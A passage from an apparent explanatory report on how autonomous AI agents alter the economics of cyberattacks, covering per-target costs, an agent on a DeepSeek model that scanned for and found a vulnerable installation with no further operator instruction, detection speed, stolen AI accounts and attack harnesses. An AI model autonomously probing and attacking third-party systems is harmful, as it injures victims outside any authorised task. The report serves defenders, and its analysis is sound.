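NorForge's figures give a rough idea of how this changes the choice of victims. Suppose a human intruder costs $400 a day, tries one target a day and succeeds against one in twelve, about the same rate as Cairn. Each success then costs $4,800. With Cairn it costs about $50, so victims worth anything between those two sums become worth attacking. Florêncio and Herley's argument that attacks must pay on average still holds, but it protects far fewer people. (The $50 doesn't include the work of turning stolen data into money, so the true break-even point is higher.)

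An agent may attack without anyone deciding whether the victim is worth the effort. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an agent running on a DeepSeek model in May 2026 and recovered no instructions from its operator after the initial task. The agent searched for installations of a program with a publicly known flaw, listed 84 and identified one as vulnerable. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, by a security centre at the University of Texas, UT Austin RSOC, says nobody had to decide whether a Texas community college was worth an afternoon's work, "because the afternoon costs nothing".

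A small organisation that postponed basic security repairs because no competent criminal would bother attacking it has now lost its main reason to wait. Most of these repairs are ordinary, such as requiring a login where one is missing and removing permissions that accounts don't need. Large companies should give minor weaknesses in forgotten systems higher priority, since an agent can search for them continuously.

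Responses to break-ins also have to be faster. If an intruder can gain privileged access within three hours, an alert that staff read the next morning comes too late. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Axios that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect, but a thief may need only enough time to copy something valuable. He also said that firms that help victims recover were at capacity and that some were turning cases away. Companies that plan to call in outside experts after an attack may therefore not get help if many others need it at the same time.

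Security teams also look at how many different techniques an intruder uses to decide which break-ins need their best people. Anthropic's comparison of 16 techniques with 20 suggests that this number no longer separates beginners from experts very well. Judging a break-in by how far the intruder has got might work better.

Sabin notes that in November 2026 an unknown group infected about 178 major websites with cryptocurrency-stealing software in less than a day, apparently without AI. The group reached them all through one supplier's product. Criminals could attack on a large scale before they had AI agents, so an evaluator shouldn't attribute the whole rise in attacks to a model.

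### What still separates attackers

If almost anyone could break into a badly protected website, the number of attacks would depend mainly on how many people wanted to. Many people who are curious about hacking don't want to rob anyone. But Sanabria worries that unskilled attackers are more chaotic than professionals, because they may release an agent at random without understanding the damage it could do. Their intent may therefore be a poor predictor of the harm they cause.

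Attackers also differ in their access to victims and to models. An agent can probe any system exposed to the internet, but it doesn't have an employee's inside access or secrets that haven't leaked. Access to a capable model has become valuable enough to steal. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. The increase suggests that demand has grown faster than supply, and that companies' checks on accounts make access harder for attackers to get. Open-weight models weaken this barrier.

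Attackers with more money can buy more computing power and so make more attempts. At $4.17 a target, someone with $1,000 could try about 240 targets, while a gang with $1 million could try about 240,000. But attackers can also steal access to computing power. Amazon found that hackers had used Artex to steal credentials for AI models and then used those models for further attacks, so an attacker who starts with little money may not need much more.

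The ability to direct agents still separates the espionage group from the people who typed "fetch credit cards". Guru and colleagues expect the software that attackers build around a model to distinguish the most dangerous attackers for longer than their choice of techniques will. Free versions of this software, known as harnesses, already provide part of that advantage to other attackers. Judgement about which target or stolen file is valuable is harder to share, though better agents may need less of it from their users.

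Finally, attackers differ in how likely they are to get caught. OALABS could study an attacker because the session logs survived, and NorForge could watch a group of criminals because they had left their tools open to strangers. *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, published by TechRadar in November 2026, reports that researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed installations of Artex. A novice who uses an agent to break into a company's network doesn't necessarily learn to leave no trace. Fear of arrest may deter some of these people, but only if they realise how visible they are, and it does little to stop those whose governments won't arrest them.
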